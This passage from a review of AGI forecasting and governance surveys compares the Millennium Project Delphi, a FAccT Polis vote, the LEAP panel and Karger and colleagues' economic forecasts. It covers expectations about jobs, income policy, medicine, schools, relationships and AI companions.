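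The Delphi had twelve questions. The first six dealt with rules and design features for AGI and for the bodies that would license it, and the next five with models of global governance. The last asked participants to describe a model of their own. This left some room for ideas the organisers had not considered, but nobody rated them because there was no later survey stage. The Millennium Project found the suggestions so varied that it printed them at length instead of summarising them.

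The Millennium Project's more than 70 nodes recruited participants in their own countries, and the project also drew on its other contacts. The survey was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and that 229 of them gave at least one answer. About a third answered nothing. The report puts their number at 113, although the other two figures imply 109. The Millennium Project considers this non-response acceptable because these people may only have wanted to read the proposals, which it says has educational value.

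Later descriptions don't distinguish between people who opened the survey and people who answered it. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), the publication page for the complete study, refers to a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. On another page, The Millennium Project states that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts "assessed" the proposals. The difference between 335 and 338 hardly matters, but both figures count people who opened the survey. Only 229 answered anything, so no percentage in the results can be based on more than 229 people. Many questions probably had fewer respondents, because the 229 gave 2,109 answers, including numbers and comments, or about nine each.

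Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men and 24% women. The range of countries suggests that the nodes recruited people whom a computer science conference would not have reached, though recruitment still depended on whom the nodes knew. The respondents were a broad group of interested professionals, more like the audience of the 2022 survey than any country's electorate.

The method changed again in the third phase, when five authors each wrote a scenario of how the governance of AGI might develop up to 2035, with outcomes from failure to success. The scenarios were meant to draw context and "some content" from the first two phases, which left the authors considerable freedom. The five were Goertzel, Wood, Mariana Todorova, Jose Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chief executive, who has since chaired an expert panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the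 UN General Assembly. Cordeiro had earlier commented in Wood's first survey, so at least four of the five had already contributed to the study or to related surveys. The scenarios are therefore better read as reflections on the results by the organisers and people close to them than as answers from a third group of respondents.

The Millennium Project released the complete 169-page study on 15 August 2026, more than two and a half years after the Delphi participants answered. The scenarios may be less dated than the ratings, which came from people who had known ChatGPT for about a year. The project now also invites the public to vote in Polis on questions about AGI, from licensing to global institutions.

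### A research community votes on its future, 2025

*Participatory Governance for AGI Societal Impact*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes a vote by members of the community around FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They voted on the future of the conference and its field, not on AGI, despite the paper's title. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, give a much fuller account of what appears to be the same exercise.

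It began with a workshop at the conference on 26 June 2025. Three pairs of participants completed prompts such as "FAccT is", "FAccT should not" and "FAccT is doing well in". They produced 33 statements, which the organisers put into Polis that day. The workshop participants could vote first. The organisers then invited everyone on the conference's mailing list and general Slack channel to vote, and kept voting open until 1 August.

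In this second phase, participants could add statements of up to 140 characters in any form. The organisers did not moderate them, because removing statements as irrelevant or repetitive can silence the people who wrote them. By the end there were 61 statements, and the organisers discarded two as incomplete or unintelligible. Six people meeting in person in the first phase had written more than half of the statements that everyone else voted on.

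In all, 128 people voted, equivalent to about 6.5% of the Slack channel's 1,966 members. Half of them voted on at least 40 statements. Only nine came back to vote on newer statements, so statements from the workshop received more votes than those people added towards the end. Reminders had a large effect, and around half of the voters joined shortly after the organisers announced the final deadline.

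The organisers collected no demographic information because they thought anonymity mattered more. Anonymity made it safer for people to criticise a conference at which they might want to present their work. But without demographic information, nobody can tell whether, for example, people who need visas voted differently from those who do not. In a third step, the organisers wrote a report and gave a draft to the conference's leadership. The participants did not help write the report and had no authority over what the leadership would do with it.

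Dudy and colleagues sorted the statements into eleven themes, including the programme, prices, visas and the influence of industry. One of the most widely supported practical proposals was to hold local meetings for people who could not get a visa; 71% agreed and nobody disagreed. None of the themes is AGI, so the exercise provides no evidence about what anyone expects AGI to do.

The ICLR paper proposes that participatory tools of this kind could help institutions oversee AGI's effects on society and keep their priorities in line with people's values. The vote shows that a small team can collect and sort a community's complaints in five weeks. But a conference has a known membership and a leadership that can accept a report, and AGI has no equivalent of either. Even in this easier setting, participants agreed more about ideals than about how to achieve them, and one submitted a statement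 on Polis that the tool was not a useful way to discuss such issues.

### LEAP, since 2025

LEAP's organisers wanted precise forecasts that they could check later, from people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel after its first three waves. By then, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

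The organisers found the experts by listing people who met set criteria. Computer scientists qualified by having many citations or a highly rated paper at a leading conference. Economists could qualify by publishing well-cited work on AI and technology, and people in industry could qualify by helping to build a leading model or working at a well-funded company. The policy group came from the research staff of institutions prominent in the debate. The organisers also invited everyone on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the hundred most influential people in AI, and twelve joined. Invited experts could recommend others, subject to conditions such as a minimum number of citations.

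Most of the people on these lists did not take part, and the rate varied by field. Of the 881 policy specialists listed, 96 (about 11%) completed a survey, compared with 57 of the 1,640 people in industry (about 3.5%). These figures differ from the panel's totals partly because some people later moved jobs and changed category. The organisers weight the answers so that each of the four fields counts equally. Without this, policy specialists would make up more than a third of the expert result. The organisers also weight by factors such as age, experience and employment at a top AI laboratory.

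The public panel came from an online platform where people take part in paid research. The organisers began with about 2,600 people who had worked diligently on their earlier projects. They then recruited more Republicans over 50 and people whose education had ended with high school, because both groups were scarce. Weighting brings the panel close to the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party, but it cannot correct for the panel's willingness to answer long questionnaires, which most Americans presumably don't share.

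All three groups are paid, which is unusual among these five exercises. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. In the first three waves, the median time spent on a survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

Forecasters can also win prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, under which they can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1, one that does not counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Forecasts for 2040 can't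 be scored until then, so the organisers also include questions that will be settled much sooner, the earliest by the end of 2025. They hope to learn whether people who are right about the near future also hold distinctive views about the distant future.

Each wave has five or six questions. For a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, panellists usually give three figures, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This separates each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people, which a single estimate would mix up. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations.

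According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second wave, on AI in science, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports. In that wave, panellists made conditional forecasts, predicting life expectancy, economic growth and other outcomes under different speeds of AI progress. The organisers had planned monthly waves, so ten in just over a year is slightly slower than planned.

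In most waves, LEAP asked the panel new questions, on subjects from robotics to geopolitics. It did not repeat a question from its first wave until the eighth, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute could then compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves. This is a much firmer basis for studying changes of mind than the reopened survey of 2022, but so far it covers only one question, about the overall size of AI's impact by 2040.

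Panellists have shaped some of the questions. The organisers once asked them to list, in their own words, the cognitive limitations of current AI systems. The next wave asked what percentage of LEAP's experts will agree, by the end of 2030, that each of the most common answers is a serious limitation. Building a question from open-ended answers in this way resembles the opening step of a classic Delphi study. The organisers also accept suggestions for new topics.

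Delphi organisers include a summary of the panel's answers in a second round. LEAP's organisers do not, but they have published results since November 2025, so panellists can read what the others thought before the next wave. All five of LEAP's question categories, from investment in AI to its effects on society, concern what will happen. Proposals about what governments or companies should do have come mainly from the Millennium Project's study and Wood's surveys.

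The table compares the five designs.

| Exercise | Dates | Who answered | How the stages connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Rise and Implications of AGI" | Early 2022; reopened September 2022 | 199 responses from 42 countries in the first period, mostly from the organisers' contacts | Webinars on the results, then the survey again |
| Wood's surveys | From June and September 2023 | Volunteers who responded to an open invitation | Selected comments for participants to read, then new questions about AI-30 |
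| Millennium Project study | 2023 to 2026 | 55 leaders, about 25 of them in interviews; then 229 of the 338 people who signed in | Experts' views became proposals to rate, then background for five scenarios |
| FAccT vote | June to August 2025 | Six workshop participants, then 128 voters | Workshop statements opened the Polis vote; a report went to the conference's leadership |
| LEAP | Since June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public in the first three waves | The same panel throughout, with mostly new questions and some built from earlier answers |

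## What do respondents expect AGI to do to jobs and incomes, and what help do they want?

The fullest evidence on jobs and incomes comes from a single-round survey that was not one of the five staged exercises. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked five groups to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The respondents, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most results combine the company staff and policy researchers into a group of 52 "AI experts". The typical economist expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economy to change much less.

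The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 the organisers contacted finished it, and 26 of those did not meet the criteria for their group. The organisers also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. Still, few better sources exist. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on an economics blog, predicted that these would be the best estimates available for some time.

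### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match humans on cost and reliability.

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
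- *Rapid*: AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The rapid scenario comes closest to AGI, though none of the scenarios is called that. It requires more than LEAP's definition does, because it includes physical work. Economists on average gave it a 14% chance, against 47% for moderate and 39% for slow progress. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public 18%. These figures may already be low, because when LEAP's organisers put a shortened version of the survey to their own panel in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey. The two samples differ, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

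The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it. Respondents first gave an unconditional forecast, based on everything they believed about the future, and then a conditional forecast for each scenario. This separates their beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the economy, which a single forecast would combine.

Suppose two economists both forecast annual growth of 2.5%, and both expect 2% if AI does not progress rapidly. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 7% growth (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5). The second gives it a 50% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5). If AI does progress rapidly, the first economist should raise her forecast by 4.5 percentage points and the second by only half a point.

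### Growth, work and wealth in 2050

The table gives the median forecasts for 2050 in per cent. The growth figures are annual averages for the second half of the 2040s. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, unconditional | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
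| Growth, rapid scenario | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Participation, unconditional | 58.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| Participation, rapid scenario | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, unconditional | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, rapid scenario | 80.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% annual growth is fairly optimistic compared with those of most official and private forecasters. Growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, but those forecasters expect it to slow to about 2% by the end of the decade, partly because the population is ageing.

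In the rapid scenario, economists and AI experts together give a median of about 4% growth. On the economists' figures, growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% by the late 2040s would make the economy about a quarter larger in 2050.

Economists expect participation to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of this fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They compare this scenario with one of slow progress, in which economists expect participation to fall to 59.2%, mostly because of ageing. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the 7-point fall, and equals about 11 million of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. Karger and colleagues round both figures down because the method is crude. A world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

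Economists still expect unemployment of only 6% in this scenario. The two forecasts are compatible because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Someone who loses a job to AI and eventually stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed but still lowers the participation rate. A government that tracked only unemployment could miss most of the change.

Economists expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050, or to $100,000 if AI progress is rapid. But they expect most of the gain to go to people who own assets. In the rapid scenario, workers' share of national output would fall from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023 and the highest level since 1939. AI experts expect faster growth than economists do in this scenario but a lower median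 income, $95,000, because they expect workers' share to fall to 40%.

If AI progress is rapid, economists expect white-collar jobs to keep their share of the labour force, at about 20%, while blue-collar jobs fall from 13% to 8% and care and service jobs rise from 46% to 57%. AI experts and superforecasters forecast lower white-collar shares, of 18% and 16% respectively. These forecasts do not fit the common fear that office jobs will go first. Only the public expects care and service jobs to shrink as a share.

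Americans generally sound more worried in opinion polls than the public group does here. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who thought it would not create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by 30 points. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) were also hopeful about science and worried about jobs. These results are compatible with the public's forecasts in the survey, because a person can doubt that AI will create jobs without expecting millions of people to stop working. The public group also saw decades of economic statistics before answering, which attitude polls usually don't provide.

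### Why do the experts disagree?

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To do this, they split up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that forecaster's probabilities, and then a growth figure from the range that the forecaster considers possible in that scenario. Call the forecaster I and the growth figure Y, and let R record whether progress is rapid. Slow and moderate progress count as a single alternative. With E for an average and Var for a variance, the total splits into four parts:

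Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Two invented examples show what the parts measure. In both, each growth forecast by forecasters A and B has a standard deviation of one percentage point. In the first example, they agree that growth will be 6% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but A gives rapid progress a 90% chance and B gives it 10%. In the second, both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but A expects 8% growth with it and B expects 4%. The table lists the parts in the order of the formula, and its last column gives the actual results from the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

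| Source of variance | A and B disagree about AI | A and B disagree about the economy | Economists, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's doubt about growth in a given scenario | 1 | 1 | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 0 | 2 | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen | 1.44 | 4 | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 2.56 | 0 | 0.3% |
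| Total | 5 | 7 | 100% |

When A and B disagree about AI, A's overall forecast is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2, or 5.6%, and B's is 2.4%. Each is 1.6 points from their average of 4%, and 1.6 squared is 2.56. When they disagree about the economy, their forecasts for rapid progress are each 2 points from an average of 6%, and 2 squared is 4, which we halve because rapid progress has a 50% chance.

Disagreement about how growth would respond to a given level of AI accounts for 16.1% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts, while disagreement about the level itself accounts for 0.3%. If they all agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030, they would still disagree about growth almost as much as they do now. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from individual economists being unsure what growth would be even if they knew the scenario. For participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's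 effects accounts for a larger share of the variance, 40%.

The method probably understates disagreement about AI. Two people could both imagine "rapid" progress but picture different robots, and the formula would count the gap in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, though the written explanations suggest most respondents pictured something similar. Combining slow and moderate progress has the same effect, because economists who disagree about which is more likely will give different forecasts for the combined scenario. However, combining them cannot explain much of the 16.1%, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points.

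### The case for much larger effects

Even with rapid AI progress, no group's median forecast came near the growth rates of around 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. The argument for such rates starts from the scarcity of people. A company can build a second factory in a year or two, but nobody can double the number of engineers that quickly. If AI could do the work of both the factory staff and the engineers, companies could spend their profits on more AI, which would produce more goods and better ideas and so pay for still more AI. Growth would then speed up instead of settling at a steady rate. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also cite a study by Korinek, who models productivity growth of more than 18% a year, with wages collapsing unless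 governments redistribute income.

The economists in the survey mostly replied that new technologies take decades to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers existed long before they noticeably raised productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the study, economists also pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth.

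Several of Wood's respondents had criticised this reliance on history two years earlier, when he asked which economic effects of AGI planners should think about most. Kristian Freed wrote on Transpolitica that the industrial revolution was a poor guide because AI could replace vast groups of knowledge workers within years. Vid expected AI to spread in five years, compared with 150 for mechanisation, because companies already run on software that it can plug into. He considered mass unrest inevitable. Jose Cordeiro, by contrast, foresaw "a world of abundance". Wood asked for comments rather than numbers, so his results don't show how many respondents shared each view.

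Vid's point about software applies well to office work, but not to a company that needs a new power station. Delay is therefore a strong reason to expect modest effects by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, since twenty years is enough time to build many power stations. Economists who forecast slow growth that far ahead have to rely more on other reasons, such as an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest.

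Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past figures because the questionnaire displayed them so prominently. The overall medians also don't show how much a minority of economists differs from the rest. About 23% of economists expect growth of at least 5% in the late 2020s if progress is rapid, and this group also expects fewer people to work. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 in that scenario is 46.6%, against 58% for the other economists. When the organisers combined all the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

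Current data cannot settle whether AI will cause mass unemployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small so far, and a panel of forecasters run by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expects US unemployment of about 4.4% in June 2027. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in employment, but Amodei's five-year period runs until 2030. American economists polled in May by the University of Chicago's Clark Center were rather unsure about AI's effect on jobs, according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

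### Retraining, basic income or a guaranteed job?

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt each of six policies, and told respondents how the government would pay for it. The table gives the percentage of each group who answered yes to adopting the policy as described or with minor changes. Respondents could also answer "no" or "unsure".

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
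|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 71.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Job guarantee: a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |
| Compute tax: a charge on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 30.5 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 55.2 |
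| "Manhattan Project": 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI | 55.8 | 34.6 | 21.1 | 44.6 |

Every group likes retraining best. The public also wants broader help, and is about four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee. Just under half of the public supports basic income, while 30% oppose it. Its cost may have put some people off, since it came with a 15% tax on all goods and services, compared with a 0.5% tax for the job guarantee.

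Economists and the public expect the policies to have similar effects. The median economist thinks a job guarantee would raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, and the median member of the public thinks 2. For basic income, economists expect a fall of 2 points and the public a fall of 1. Economists expect the job guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies, yet they support it least. In their comments, many doubted that the government could find productive work for everyone who asked. So economists seem to judge the policy by whether the jobs would be worth doing, while much of the public may care more that people have jobs, a difference that more evidence about AI would not resolve.

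Economists also expect little from retraining, although 71.8% support it. They expect it to add only half a point to participation, or one point if AI progresses rapidly. Some wrote that retraining will not keep up if AI improves faster than people can learn new skills.

The question about support did not specify a scenario. Most economists consider rapid progress unlikely, so their answers mainly reflect what they want for an economy much like today's. The 37.4% who favour basic income is therefore not a measure of how many would favour it after AGI. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would make basic income inevitable, and one economist argued that it could then prevent civil breakdown.

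Wood's respondents, who were asked specifically about AGI, were more willing to consider a basic income. Freed thought some form of it would be necessary. Raphael Royo-Reece suggested a levy on each industry based on the extent to which AI had replaced its workers. The money could go to people leaving the industry, to everyone who works in it, or to the whole public as the start of a basic income. This would tie the amount of help to the amount of disruption, which none of the six policies does directly. But officials would have to estimate how much of an industry's output came from AI, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate.

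A much larger American survey supports the finding on retraining. In *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), the policy group CSAIP and the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested 79 economic policies. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the 79, and by at least 40 percentage points for the twelve most popular. Policies on jobs and training were more popular than those on taxes, income support or ownership of companies.

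CSAIP helps to develop such policies, so it has an interest in finding them popular, though it did include opposing arguments. Its survey also didn't let people say they were unsure, which makes its figures look higher. In Karger and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of the public said they were unsure about basic income and the job guarantee. Both surveys concern American policies. In a country that already pays laid-off workers most of their old wages for a year or more, better unemployment insurance might seem less urgent than it does in America, and retraining or shorter working hours might seem more urgent.

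## What do respondents expect for public services and social life?

Respondents are more hopeful about medicine than about schools, and most expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships. Few of the questions behind these findings mention AGI; most are about "AI", which means different things to different people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults which technology the term first brought to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who expects "AI" to improve schools may therefore be picturing a better ChatGPT rather than a machine that can do everything a teacher does.

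### Medicine

The questions closest to what AGI would do for health are in LEAP's tenth wave, from summer 2026. Panellists forecast outcomes assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble those in Karger and colleagues' survey. In the version the Forecasting Research Institute described in 2025, AI in the rapid scenario also does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer.

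Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Experts expect US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The institute's headline gain of almost 16 years includes the six expected even with slow progress, so faster AI progress accounts for only about ten.

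Some of that gain may come from the scenario, because a panellist who remembered the 2025 description had to assume new cancer cures before forecasting. The forecast for infectious diseases is more surprising, because effective drugs for all three already exist. Many panellists wrote that people still die of these diseases because of poverty and poor health systems, and doubted that AI-discovered treatments would help much in the near term. Several thought AI could save lives by reducing poverty instead.

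LEAP's second wave, in 2025, included a narrower question about drug discovery. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the public's median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 45%. Superforecasters rarely expect more from AI than experts do. Murphy and colleagues also found that a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of this revenue in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

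Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that getting a drug approved in America typically takes more than ten years. This is a strong reason to expect little by 2030 but a weaker one for 2040. Panellists also disagreed about what counts as an AI-discovered drug, and some noted that a single best-selling drug could decide the result. Cures for several rare diseases might barely affect the share of sales, so it is a poor measure of what patients would gain.

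Many people expect medical progress from AI without expecting AGI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of a random sample of Swedish adults. Of the 1,026 respondents, 82.6% expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs, but 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. At least about half the sample must therefore have expected the breakthroughs but not the machines.

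### Schools and government offices

The public has been less hopeful about education. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports a public poll and an expert survey conducted for Elon University in autumn 2023. Ipsos polled a representative sample of 1,021 American adults, and a non-random sample of about 250 technology experts answered each question. The table shows the percentage of each group that expected AI's impact by 2040 to be more positive than negative, or the reverse.

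| Service | Public, positive | Public, negative | Experts, positive | Experts, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 36 | 22 | 78 | 16 |
| Primary and secondary schools | 24 | 34 | 49 | 27 |
| Colleges and universities | 24 | 34 | 51 | 25 |

The gap between the public and the experts is partly an effect of the questionnaires. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024) shows that about a fifth of the public answered "not sure" for each service, while the experts' results include no such answer. But leaving out the unsure raises the public's positive share for health care only to about 47%, still far below the experts' 78%. The ratings also don't show whether people worried about cheating, bad teaching or something else.

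There is even less evidence on government services. Rainie and Anderson asked only the experts about "interactions with institutions such as government and corporations", and 39% expected a mostly positive effect while 31% expected a mostly negative one. Because the question combines government and corporations, the answers are weak evidence about either. The experts were more pessimistic about criminal justice, where 40% expected AI to do more harm than good and 25% expected more good than harm, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

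More recent evidence comes from public service workers, but it concerns the tools they already have. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025. About a third worked in education and a fifth in health care. They volunteered through a paid research website, so they probably use AI more than their colleagues.

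Overall, 74% of respondents had used some form of AI at work, often without waiting for their employers to adopt it. In the EU countries, 86% of education workers used it, but only 22% said their organisation had adopted it. Use was lowest in social welfare and housing, at 53%. Among users of generative AI, more than 70% wrote emails with it, while few used it to work directly with the public. About 80% of users said it made them more productive. These answers are about office work with chatbots, so we cannot learn from them what a school or welfare office would be like if AI could do most of its staff's work.

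### Problem-solving, decisions and relationships

In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Panellists also judged whether AI would make people better or worse at particular things. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a representative poll from June 2025 on the same abilities. The table compares the two surveys in per cent, with LEAP figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column leaves out Pew respondents who did not answer "better", "worse" or "neither".

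| AI will make people | LEAP experts | LEAP public | Pew, everyone | Pew, undecided left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7 | 48.6 | 29 | 35 |
| Better at making difficult decisions | 58.3 | 36.9 | 19 | 24 |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4 | 66.7 | 50 | 63 |

Experts and LEAP's public panel differ widely on problem-solving and decisions, but they nearly agree on relationships. Superforecasters are similar to the experts on problem-solving, with 69.8% expecting improvement, but only 50.9% expect relationships to suffer. The last column suggests that LEAP's public panel is more optimistic about people's reasoning than Americans in general, but about equally worried about relationships. The panel's members regularly answer long questionnaires about AI, which may have made them more confident in it. Opinion may also have changed in the ten months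 between the surveys.

The wording may explain some of the disagreement between experts and the public. "People's ability to solve problems" could mean what they can do with AI's help or without it. An expert who imagines an engineer with a powerful assistant would answer "better", while a parent who imagines a child copying homework from a chatbot would answer "worse", and both could be right. The distinction matters less for relationships, because an assistant cannot have a friendship on someone's behalf.

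Experts' answers in another Elon survey fit this explanation. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), nearly 300 experts considered how AI would change twelve human abilities within a decade. They expected mostly negative change in people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts, but mostly positive change in decision-making and problem-solving, which makes sense if people think less but have better tools. They also expected empathy and social intelligence to decline. In July 2025, the survey firm SSRS asked 1,005 American adults about the same abilities. These respondents expected more harm than good for all twelve (*Public Views on Being Human in 2035*).

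People already worried about AI's effect on relationships before these surveys. In Elon University's 2023 survey, 46% of the public and 46% of the experts expected AI to do relationships more harm than good by 2040. But few people say AI has harmed their own relationships. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that Americans most often thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships. About half of American adults did not use chatbots, so this is only weak evidence against future harm.

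*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports Elon University's latest survey, which is about whether people will cope with AI. More than 4,000 experts were invited and 386 responded. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient to that change or not resilient at all. A majority (56%) expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That phrase is too broad to be of much use, since it covers everything from recommending a film to automatically refusing a loan.

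In their more specific written answers, the experts worried most that people would lose control over their own lives as they came to rely on AI in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis without being able to check or contest its conclusions. Many also thought that AI companions designed to please would make people less patient and empathetic with each other. Paul Saffo predicted that people with AI will choose never to be alone, just as people with electric light choose not to sit in the dark. Many respondents expected most people to accept AI's influence passively. If they are right, later polls could find people satisfied with AI even as they lose the independence these experts want to protect.

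### AI companions

Murphy and colleagues estimated that 6% of adults used AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships in 2025. The median expert in LEAP's early waves expected this share to reach 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040.

Estimates of current use depend heavily on the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a broad definition much like LEAP's. Of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) covers dedicated companion services such as Replika. About a fifth of respondents had tried one, and 7.6% of those, or about 1.5% of the whole sample,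 used one daily.

Anyone who checks LEAP's forecast in 2030 will therefore need to use the forecast's broad wording. A poll about companion apps alone would leave out people who talk to ChatGPT about a bad day, and could make an accurate forecast look much too high.

### Longer and richer lives, but no happier

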